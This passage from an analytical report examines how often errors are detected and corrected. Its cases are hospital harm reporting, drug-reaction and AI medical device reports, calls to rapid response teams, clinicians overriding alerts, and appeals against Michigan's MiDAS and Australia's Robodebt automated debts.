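Some of the increase could therefore come from the broader definition. It is hard to judge how much, partly because HHS OIG's 2022 report describes the old 14% figure as covering "other internal surveillance systems" too. HHS OIG also asked hospitals about the 2008 events after roughly two years but about the 2018 events after about five, which gave hospitals more time to lose the later records and would make the increase look smaller. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, says only that hospitals "may have improved".

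The broader definition might also help explain why the share of captured events that hospitals investigated fell from 70% to 35%. An automatic alert can record an event even if no one thought it worth reporting.

### Why staff did not record the harm

Staff regarded 46% of the missed events in the 2018 sample as known complications or side effects of treatment rather than harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the other explanations. Staff could not distinguish 20% of the missed events from the patient's underlying disease, and recording the event was not standard practice in 16% of cases. Another 4% became apparent only after discharge. Hospitals accepted that their systems should have captured the remaining 8% that they explained.

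Better compliance with existing practice would therefore have raised the capture rate only from 35% to about 39%, even if hospitals had captured every event they agreed they should have. If they had also captured the events that staff did not regard as harm, the rate would have reached about 62%.

Lapses in reporting were a larger part of the problem in the earlier sample. Administrators said that 25% of the events in that sample were of a kind staff commonly reported, but that staff had failed to report them in these cases, perhaps because they were busy or thought a colleague would. Staff probably had not seen another 62% as reportable, often because nobody had made a perceptible error. This suggests that many staff thought incident reports were for recording mistakes.

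Staff reported every patient fall in the 2008 sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a definite moment. An infection develops over days and can look like part of the illness. Administrators at 34 hospitals said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of these hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

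Definitions of patient harm still vary between hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, several hospitals required staff to record only harm that led to serious injury or death. A hospital with more reports than another may therefore just have a broader definition. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions, and its website lists this as unimplemented. OIG also asked the agency that runs Medicare to have hospital inspectors prioritize the rule on tracking harm, but closed that recommendation in November 2025 although the agency had not carried it out.

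The same beliefs can also keep a captured event from being investigated. When hospitals decided not to investigate, they often explained that the event was an expected complication or that nobody could have prevented it. Patients are not well placed to object, because hospitals told them about only around a third of the harm events.

### Whether hospitals capture severe harm more often

Neither study found evidence that hospital staff report serious harm more reliably than minor harm. In the 2008 sample, staff reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability (11%), close to the overall rate of 14%. The unreported deaths included four from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. With only 18 severe events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%, so the sample can't rule out that staff report the most severe harm moderately more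 often. A broader comparison between adverse events and temporary harm also found no significant difference in reporting (p = 0.74).

Hospitals in the 2018 sample were also no more likely to capture adverse events than temporary harm. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures, presumably missing 73% of these events. Becker's Hospital Review reports instead that such harm accounted for 73% of all missed events, which can't be right because it made up only 22% of all events in the 2022 study. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care.

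### Reporting outside the hospital

Hospitals must report some harm to outside bodies, which can then compare hospitals or press them to act. Medicare requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and can reduce payments to those that don't. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also had mandatory reporting systems, mostly for a narrow set of serious events.

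HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) checked the 94 captured events against these rules. Hospitals should have reported 15 of them but reported only five, or 33% (rough 95% interval: 15% to 58%). They reported four of the nine infections covered by Medicare's rules and one of the eight events covered by state rules. Two of the 15 events fell under both.

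The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm. One patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. Hospital staff could not confirm whether they had reported the case. HHS OIG counted such cases as unreported, so the true number of reports may be slightly higher than five.

Misunderstanding the rules seems to have been a common reason for not reporting harm. One hospital did not report a gut infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it. HHS OIG's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

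The 33% leaves out reportable events that hospitals never captured. If hospitals captured reportable events at the same 35% rate as other harm, about 12% of all reportable events reached the right outside body. An earlier HHS OIG study found that hospitals had reported three of 35 events covered by state rules, or 9%. That study included uncaptured events, so the difference between its 9% and the newer 33% does not show that outside reporting nearly quadrupled.

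### Adverse drug reactions

Regulators in many countries also collect reports of suspected drug reactions from doctors and patients. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites research by Hazell and colleagues that found as many as 94% of reactions went unreported. Researchers obtained such figures by comparing the reports with reactions found through separate monitoring in hospitals and general practices.

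Severe reactions can go unreported too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin detaches. A Canadian study covered by the review identified 674 cases over six years, of which only 4% had been reported to the national monitoring programme. By contrast, a study at a single Australian centre found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. The gap suggests that local practice can affect reporting more than the severity of the reaction does, although one centre may not be typical of its country.

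Reports can increase without regulators hearing of a larger share of serious reactions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) notes that reports to the European database have increased. The growth seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions, after European law changed in 2012. The study describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown.

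### Harm involving AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States and keeps a database of reports about deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Reporting is optional for individual doctors and patients, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains.

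Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023. Microbe identification systems and home blood glucose monitors accounted for 63% of the reports. They also write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but in their own table the four most-reported product types account for only 82%. They caution that the most-reported products may not be especially unsafe, since their makers may report more diligently. A remote patient monitoring platform had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

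Many reports contained too little information to determine what had gone wrong. None included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither indicated that the device was responsible.

Some faults in AI devices produce no single event to report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. Any one of these predictions could be reasonable, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares many predictions with the patients' outcomes, so reminding doctors to file reports would not close this gap in coverage.

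Recalls provide a partial test of the reporting system, because they identify some devices with known problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, of which only 14 had a report in the FDA's database, and 22 had neither an FDA report nor a published safety notice in any of 18 European countries.

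These figures do not give a trigger rate for harm. A company may discover a fault and recall the device before it hurts anyone, and the researchers searched by product and company name, which could have missed some reports. Some of the reports may also have come after the recall. Even so, a clean record is weak evidence that a device has no faults, since half of the recalled devices had a clean record. A report is more informative, since manufacturers recalled 27% of the devices with an FDA report and 3% of those without one.

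No one has yet studied harm from AI devices the way HHS OIG studied harm in hospitals. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), an evidence review, found no single estimate of how often these devices cause harm relative to how much people use them.

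## Calling for help on hospital wards

A rapid response team can prevent harm, whereas an incident report usually comes after it. The team, typically including a doctor and a nurse from intensive care, comes to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reports that Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first such team in 1989. Hospitals in many countries now have one. Most of these teams depend on ward staff to call them.

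### Written thresholds

Hospitals set written thresholds for when staff should call a medical emergency team. In MERIT, a large Australian trial of these teams, the thresholds included a pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute, fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute, and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) below 90. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient whose readings were normal.

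Nurses record the readings, so researchers can find the patients who crossed a threshold and check whether anyone called for help. The share of these patients for whom someone called serves as a trigger rate. Measuring it doesn't require a panel of physicians, which HHS OIG needed to find wrongful insurance denials. The measure is imperfect because some patients cross a threshold without being in danger and others deteriorate without crossing one.

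The measured rate also depends on how often staff take readings. Difonzo cites a study of five hospitals in which only 17% of patients had complete records after major surgery. In another study, staff failed to call for help for 81% of patients with automated monitoring and 53% of those with traditional monitoring. The automated monitors may simply have recorded more threshold crossings, so that better records made the trigger rate look worse.

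### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as usual. The investigators randomised whole hospitals because ward staff could hardly follow the calling rules for some patients and ignore them for others. They recorded events for two months, spent four months training staff in the 12 hospitals, then compared the two groups for six months. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

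| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | New team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team calls | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the main outcome was only 9% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the hospitals with a new team, staff called the team for 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

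Some of those patients met the criteria only minutes before the event, which left staff little time to call. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) gives MERIT's figures for patients who had met the criteria for more than 15 minutes. In this group, staff made no call before 30% of the cardiac arrests and about half of the unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths. All these figures cover only patients who had a bad outcome. They leave out patients whom the team stabilised on the ward, so staff may have called for a larger share of all patients who met the criteria.

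### What the null result can show

MERIT tested the effect of introducing a medical emergency team after four months of training. It gives no good evidence that this helps, though it can't rule out a moderate benefit. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) lists each hospital's results. In the first two months, the main outcome ranged from 0.6 to 19.8 events per 1,000 admissions. Because the trial had only 23 hospitals and they differed so much, it was likely to miss anything but a large effect.

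The trial provides much less evidence about how well the team treats the patients it sees. Buist and colleagues argue that it could not measure this, because so many patients never received the intervention. Suppose staff called in time for 30% of the patients heading for one of these events, and the team prevented a third of the events among them. The total would fall by 10%, which is about the size of the difference in MERIT that was not statistically significant. But a team that prevented no events could have produced the same data, so we can't tell from the null result whether the trigger rate or the correction rate was too low.

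Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009) used the same trial's data to examine this question in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*. For every 10% increase in the proportion of calls that were early, hospitals had 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6) and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths. They found no such relationship for the combined outcome. The result for arrests partly follows from the definition of an "early" call, which was one not associated with an arrest or death. If a hospital has fewer cardiac arrests for any reason, it makes fewer calls about arrests, so a larger proportion of its calls count as early.

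Buist and colleagues reported better results from their own hospital in Dandenong, near Melbourne, where cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions between 2000 and 2005. They credited years of training and support for ward staff. Calls rose by 46%, to 311 in 2005. That was 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, the same rate as in MERIT, so the number of calls alone can't explain the different results. The calls may have come earlier or concerned patients who needed them more. The audit had no comparison hospital, and doctors may also have written more orders not to resuscitate.

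*Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* reports 88.2 calls per 1,000 admissions at a Californian hospital between 2013 and 2018, about ten times the rate in MERIT. The hospital used different criteria from MERIT's, and staff had to call when a patient showed two of eight warning signs. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show how much more often its staff called for patients who needed help.

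### Missed and delayed calls since MERIT

Calls still often come late. *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,214 patients whom the team at Bern University Hospital saw between 2012 and 2019. Half (49.9%) had already met a calling criterion in the 24 hours before the call. Each hour between the first abnormal reading and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days. Delay may not have caused all of this increase, since the researchers could adjust for only a few differences between patients. The study also includes only patients for whom someone called the team, so it can't provide a trigger rate.

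British hospitals combine several vital signs into a score called NEWS-2. A score of 5 or more should normally prompt an urgent review. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) covered 765 admissions to respiratory wards in Nottingham. Outside office hours, nurses recorded 8,971 sets of readings that scored 5 or more, and only 586 of these (6.5%) led directly to an urgent review. Even at a score of 9, the share was about 11%.

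The 6.5% is not comparable with MERIT's 30% because it counts readings rather than patients. One sick patient can produce a high score every few hours, and a doctor who has already set a treatment plan need not return each time. At least one urgent review took place in 43% of the admissions. Nurses could also decide that a high score didn't need an urgent review, as national guidance allows, and some patients with chronic illness have high scores even when stable.

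When doctors did come, they changed the treatment in 57.6% of cases. The rate might have been lower for the high scores that nobody passed on, since staff presumably called about the patients who worried them most. Staff also requested 101 reviews, about 15% of the total, for patients who scored below 5, whom a purely automatic rule at that threshold would have missed.

Nine of the 31 studies in Difonzo's review measured missed or delayed calls, and they found rates from 21.4% to 57%. The studies counted delays of anywhere from 15 minutes to 24 hours, which probably explains part of the spread. In one of them, delayed calls fell from 40.3% in an earlier group of patients to 22% in a group treated five years after the system began.

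### Why staff do not call

In 2001, a previously healthy 47-year-old man died at Dandenong after staff monitored and treated him but did not make an emergency call. He had a fast pulse and low blood pressure for 14 hours after chest surgery. The nurses recorded the readings and rang a junior doctor, who came promptly, started treatment and spoke to a more senior colleague. Four junior doctors looked after the patient in turn. All were concerned and knew that he met the criteria for an emergency call, but each passed the problem to the next shift or to someone more senior. Staff later said that he had looked "too well" for an emergency call. The coroner found that the failure to call contributed to his death.

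The most common reason for not calling was similar in an Australian study that Difonzo cites. In 51.8% of cases, staff believed they had the situation under control. Hierarchy is also a recurring reason across countries. In one survey, 72% of nurses said they would call the ward doctor before the team, and in another, 62% named the doctor covering the ward as the main barrier. Workload matters too. One of the reviewed studies found that staff followed the monitoring schedule less closely at night and during busy periods.

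Nurses can also feel that they have to defend a call for help. *Hospital system barriers to rapid response team activation* (2015), based on interviews with 12 nurses, reports that the need to justify the call was the strongest constraint, especially when a patient was getting worse slowly. In more recent interviews for *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, one nurse dreaded ringing doctors and apologised that the chart required it. Another followed the protocol for a patient whose blood pressure was just inside the coloured zone, but doubted that the patient was unstable.

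Such doubts are sometimes reasonable. *Meeting medical emergency response criteria for hypertension* examined general medicine patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where a systolic pressure of 200 or more is a reason to call for help. Patients who met that criterion were not more likely to die in hospital. Staff who have seen many such calls turn out to be unnecessary may become slower to call, even when a different reading is the cause for concern.

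### Automatic calling

A hospital can avoid some of these barriers by having a computer notify its rapid response team. RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, did this in 11 hospitals with the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from 31 items in the medical record. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a score above 60 sent a notice straight to the team's mobile devices. After the change, the team evaluated 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

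Even with automatic notices, the team did not evaluate five in eight high-risk patients. Some of them didn't need it, since the system did not send notices for patients who were already receiving intensive or comfort care or who had another recent alert. For the rest, the team was notified without a nurse having to decide to call, but it still decided whether to come.

Pennic writes that the study "proved" the benefit, which is too strong for a comparison of patients before and after a change. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after risk adjustment, so part of the improvement came from differences between the patients. The adjusted reduction is equivalent to a fall in the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%. If the extra evaluations caused all of that fall, roughly one in four of them saved a life, which seems implausibly high. The team may also have seen some patients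 sooner than it otherwise would have, or care may have improved in other ways.

*Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) pooled earlier studies of automatic alerts for deteriorating patients. Cardiac arrests were 40% lower with alerts, but that estimate comes from two before-and-after studies. Deaths were 20% lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 5% increase. Only two of the 18 studies reviewed were randomised, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias.

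Larger randomised trials of early warnings in general have had encouraging results. NEJM Journal Watch describes one in 74 hospital units, where a machine-learning system analysed nurses' notes for signs of deterioration. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. The system informed the ward's own staff rather than calling a team. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports on a trial of automatic sepsis alerts on 45 wards. Patients on wards with alerts were about twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, and their risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower.

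### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Automatic alerts can also fail because there are too many of them. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of allergies or dangerous combinations. The trigger rate is 100% by design for the problems the software covers, but the doctor can usually override the warning.

Clinicians override most medication alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The rates for allergy alerts can be even higher. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023. The software produced an average of 11 alerts for each patient who had any, often about past reactions such as itching or nausea.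 But clinicians also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions.

An override rate can't show neglect without some measure of how many alerts deserved attention. The same review describes a large academic hospital where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, and a later assessment classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. If clinicians there had overridden 92% of alerts, they could have acted on every significant alert or on none of them. At an override rate of 98.9%, they would have dismissed at least 86% of the significant alerts. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

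Overriding a significant alert can be the right decision. For about 58% of the allergy overrides, the clinician selected a reason that included a promise to take precautions. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney disease, clinicians overrode 59.6% of the alerts, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement. To judge these overrides, someone would have to check the records for whether clinicians took the precautions or repeated the measurement.

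Some alerts fire when they shouldn't. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It fired if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Dismissing it was reasonable, but doctors who dismiss many such alerts may stop reading other alerts, much as people who supervise coding agents may come to approve prompts out of habit.

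More selective alerts get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes software that warned only about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4% otherwise. Clinicians apparently took past use as evidence that the patient could tolerate the drug, which may not have been true for the new prescription.

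The strength of an alert also affects how often it stops a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that set off mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those with warnings and 1% of those with reminders. The rate across all levels was 33%.

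## Appeals against automated benefit debts in Michigan and Australia

The governments of Michigan and Australia used computers to decide that people owed them money. People had a right to appeal, but many did not find out about the decision in time to object, or first heard about it from a debt collector. Both governments later reviewed the decisions and withdrew a very large number of them, so it is possible to compare how many errors there were with how many appeals had caught.

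### Debts from averaged earnings

Both systems wrongly treated average income as actual income. Benefits depend on what a person earned in a given week or fortnight, but the agencies' wage records covered longer periods, so the computers used an average. For example, someone might earn 13,000 dollars in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits in the second half. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, that income comes to 500 dollars a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden 500 dollars of earnings in every fortnight on benefits.

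Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to judge unemployment claims for fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and judged claims from as far back as 2007. The state later reversed thousands of its fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. Even a correct average would have been weak evidence of fraud, since people can misreport their income by accident.

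Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from a later royal commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. The Department of Human Services compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what people had declared while on benefits. For years it had used this comparison only to pick about 20,000 files a year for staff to investigate. Under Robodebt, it wrote to people telling them to explain the difference online. If someone didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the computer averaged that figure across fortnights and raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high. The department often added a 10% penalty.

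Australian law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so an average alone could not prove a debt. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, so an error here means a debt with no legal basis, even if the person did owe some money.

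### What Michigan's re-review found

Michigan eventually reviewed its fraud findings whether or not anyone had appealed them. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by the Michigan business association SBAM, reports the results.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
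| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The lower figure for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The agency was also judging its own past decisions under pressure from a lawsuit and a member of Congress to correct them, so it could have been too reluctant or too willing to reverse findings. The reported error rate was higher earlier in the review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings examined by then were wrong, and the Associated Press (2017) put the number examined at 22,427.

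People who did appeal usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, and calls this a 92% error rate. The 92% is the overturn rate, but unlike in the insurance appeals, it was close to the error rate, because almost every decision was wrong and it therefore mattered much less which ones people chose to appeal.

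These figures do not include the number of people who appealed in time, so they can't be used to calculate a trigger rate. They do indicate how many errors the appeals process missed, because the re-review reversed 43,928 findings. If all of these were still standing when the re-review began, appeals would have had to reverse about 4,900 other findings to catch a tenth of the errors.

### How many debts reached the Australian tribunal

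Australians could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that the tribunal set aside the decision in 960 of 2,699 appeals between March 2016 and March 2017. Those appeals covered all kinds of benefit debt. SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* gives a similar share for Robodebt, one-third.

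The department responded that the decisions set aside were less than 0.1% of the reviews that had ended in a debt. That would be reassuring if the people who hadn't appealed really owed the money. Given the one-third success rate, the department's figure implies that fewer than about 0.3% of the debts had been through the tribunal.

The Royal Commission later counted the tribunal decisions that dealt with averaging. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, tribunal members were not satisfied by averaging in 431 of them and accepted it in 114. The responsible minister, Shorten, gave the first number as 424 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. By either count, there was about one ruling against averaging for every 1,800 or 1,900 debts. If the 114 decisions in the department's favour are included, roughly 0.07% of debts led to a ruling on averaging.

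That figure underestimates how many people objected. It leaves out those who asked the department to reconsider, and the commission's overview gives no count of them. It also leaves out people who sent in payslips before the computer raised a debt. Still, an internal review could help only the person who asked for it unless the department chose to learn from it, and the reviewers worked for the organisation that was defending the method.

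### Why so few people appealed

The department sent the first letter to whatever postal address or online account it had on file, even when the person had stopped receiving benefits years before, so the letter often went to an old address. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. When people didn't respond, the department used averaging to calculate a debt, so those least likely to know about the process were the most likely to end up owing money. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through it.

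Lost letters can't fully explain why there were so few appeals, though. Even if only 40% of the 526,000 people ever knew about their debts, that would be about 210,000 people, and the 545 tribunal decisions on averaging would amount to fewer than three for every thousand of them.

Others received the letter and had no reason to suspect an error. The online form asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings, and many did, because the total was correct for the year. Nobody warned them that the computer would then spread that total over fortnights when they hadn't worked. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation either. To appeal, people had to work out what had gone wrong, which the commission considered virtually impossible from the department's documents.

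Open Minds reports that the auditor in Michigan found the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, and that they could not file timely appeals as a result. A deadline that does little harm when notice is clear and prompt can end the right of appeal for someone who learns of the finding only when collection starts.

Proving that a notice never arrived can take years. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), Lillian Scott contested a fraud finding by the same agency, which MiDAS may or may not have made. The court had already held that an administrative judge lacked evidence to conclude that Scott had received the notice. Scott also argued that the notices' content was inadequate and that she had good cause for a late appeal. In a dissent published as the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v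 Dep't of Labor & Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Ins Agency* (2023), one judge would have rejected both arguments.

Michigan argued that the people who sued over MiDAS had missed a six-month deadline for bringing claims against the state. The Michigan Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to Gongwer, a political news service. Had the state won, a missed deadline would have blocked the lawsuit as well as many of the appeals.

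In Australia, people had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier. When Robodebt started, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had gathered this evidence and could require employers to provide it. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the individual, so a person could know a debt was wrong and still be unable to prove it.

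Fear and effort probably stopped other people from appealing. The commission describes people who did not want to ask a former employer for records because they had parted on bad terms or were embarrassed about having been on benefits. It also thought some had paid money they did not owe because they weren't in a position, "practically or psychologically", to show that they didn't owe it. Carney discusses such obstacles as "administrative burdens", which include the work of finding out about a process and the stress of going through it. Researchers have shown that these burdens reduce access to Australian benefits, but Carney notes that researchers haven't yet shown the same for appeals, so it is hard to tell how many appeals fear and effort prevented, compared with missing letters or missing payslips.

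How to increase the number of appeals depends on why people don't appeal. More accurate mailing addresses would not help a person without payslips, and a longer deadline would not help someone who believed the debt was correct.

### Whether one ruling can correct thousands of cases

A low appeal rate would matter much less if an agency corrected every similar case after losing an appeal. The agency could then defend a rarely used appeals process by arguing that a few appeals are enough to expose a common flaw.

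When a system makes enough decisions, at least one ruling against it can be very likely even if each decision has only a small chance of leading to one. If each Robodebt decision had a 1 in 1,800 chance of leading to a ruling against averaging, independently of the others, then 10,000 debts would produce at least one such ruling with a probability of more than 99%. The department was sending 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. Michigan would have needed even fewer cases to reveal a problem, because at least half of a random sample of ten computer-only findings would almost certainly have been wrong.

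In an earlier Australian case, one ruling settled the legal question within months. Carney cites *Green v Daniels* (1977), in which the High Court ruled on the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits to school leavers over the summer.

Robodebt failed at the later steps. On 8 March 2017, Carney, then a tribunal member, made the first of several rulings that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did what the tribunal directed in the individual cases, usually by looking for other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. An internal email whose title appears among the exhibits of the Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) refers to a third successful appeal and adds "now there's a fourth!", so someone was evidently keeping track of them.

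The tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier, so other people with the same kind of debt could not read or cite them. An appeal to the second tier would have made the rulings public, but the department didn't appeal. The law required the head of the Department of Social Services to have "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, which is weaker than a duty to follow them. The arrangements between the two departments also called for staff to refer significant legal errors upwards. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews admitted never having read one of the central decisions. The tribunal made around 13,000 decisions a year, so an important one would have been easy to overlook without a system for picking it out.

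The department could have pointed to the 114 decisions in which the tribunal accepted averaging. Those decisions made an appeal more useful, since under their own litigation principles the departments were supposed to consider whether an important point of law needed clarifying. An appeal would have either ended the scheme much earlier or given the department the legal authority it lacked.

The tribunal's independence also came under pressure. Crikey reports that Carney lost the tribunal post in 2017 and that the government had let the council overseeing the tribunal system lapse. In 2018, however, another tribunal member's decision relied on an article Carney had written about the law on averaging. That decision finally reached the Department of Social Services, which asked an outside law firm for advice. The firm's draft advice in August concluded that the law did not allow this kind of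 averaging, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

Other safeguards did not make up for this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately given the information available. The Ombudsman had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of the report, which ministers then used to defend the scheme.

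Two court cases in 2019 ended averaging. In the first, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as nil, hoping that this would end the case. Such a recalculation can give one person everything they asked for without producing a judgment that others can use. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, but as part of the settlement the Federal Court publicly declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. By then, the government's most senior legal adviser had reached the same conclusion.

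For one appeal to correct thousands of cases, the ruling has to give reasons that apply to the other cases, and someone with the power to stop the system has to receive it. The agency must then either accept the ruling or challenge it in a forum whose decision is public. It also has to find and reopen the old cases, because people who never appealed will mostly not come forward. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) addresses several of these steps by recommending systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and the publication of first-tier decisions that involve important legal conclusions or affect social security policy.

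The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, a guide for all agencies, quotes a Federal Court judge's view that following the tribunal's decisions, or appealing them, would have avoided the harm. Neither step could have spared the roughly 100,000 people who already had debts calculated by income averaging in January 2017, although reopening their cases would have shortened the harm.

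Carney is less confident that the reforms would stop the next faulty system. In Carney's view, they have restored ways to correct individual errors but do too little about errors that affect everyone. Robodebt ended because it was unlawful. If a lawful program miscalculated debts, a court might have no reason to intervene, and correcting the errors would then depend on officials being willing to apply the lessons of appeals they had lost to other cases. Carney has a personal stake in the subject, but averaging continued for 32 months after the first of Carney's rulings, which supports the concern.

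A single ruling would have done less to correct wrongful debts in Michigan than in Australia, even if the agency had been willing to act on it. Averaged wages were a factor in 72% of the reversals in one batch, so a ruling against averaging would presumably have left many of the other wrongful findings in place. On re-review, 56% of the findings that involved an investigator were upheld. Michigan therefore had to look through the files, while Australia could cancel debts as a group because they shared a legal flaw.

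### How long the corrections took

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Automated findings began | October 2013 | 2015 in pilots, September 2016 online |
| Agency stopped relying on them | August 2015 | November 2019 |
| Agency corrected past cases | 2016 to August 2017 | After May 2020 |
| Courts still dealing with compensation | July 2022 | June 2026 |

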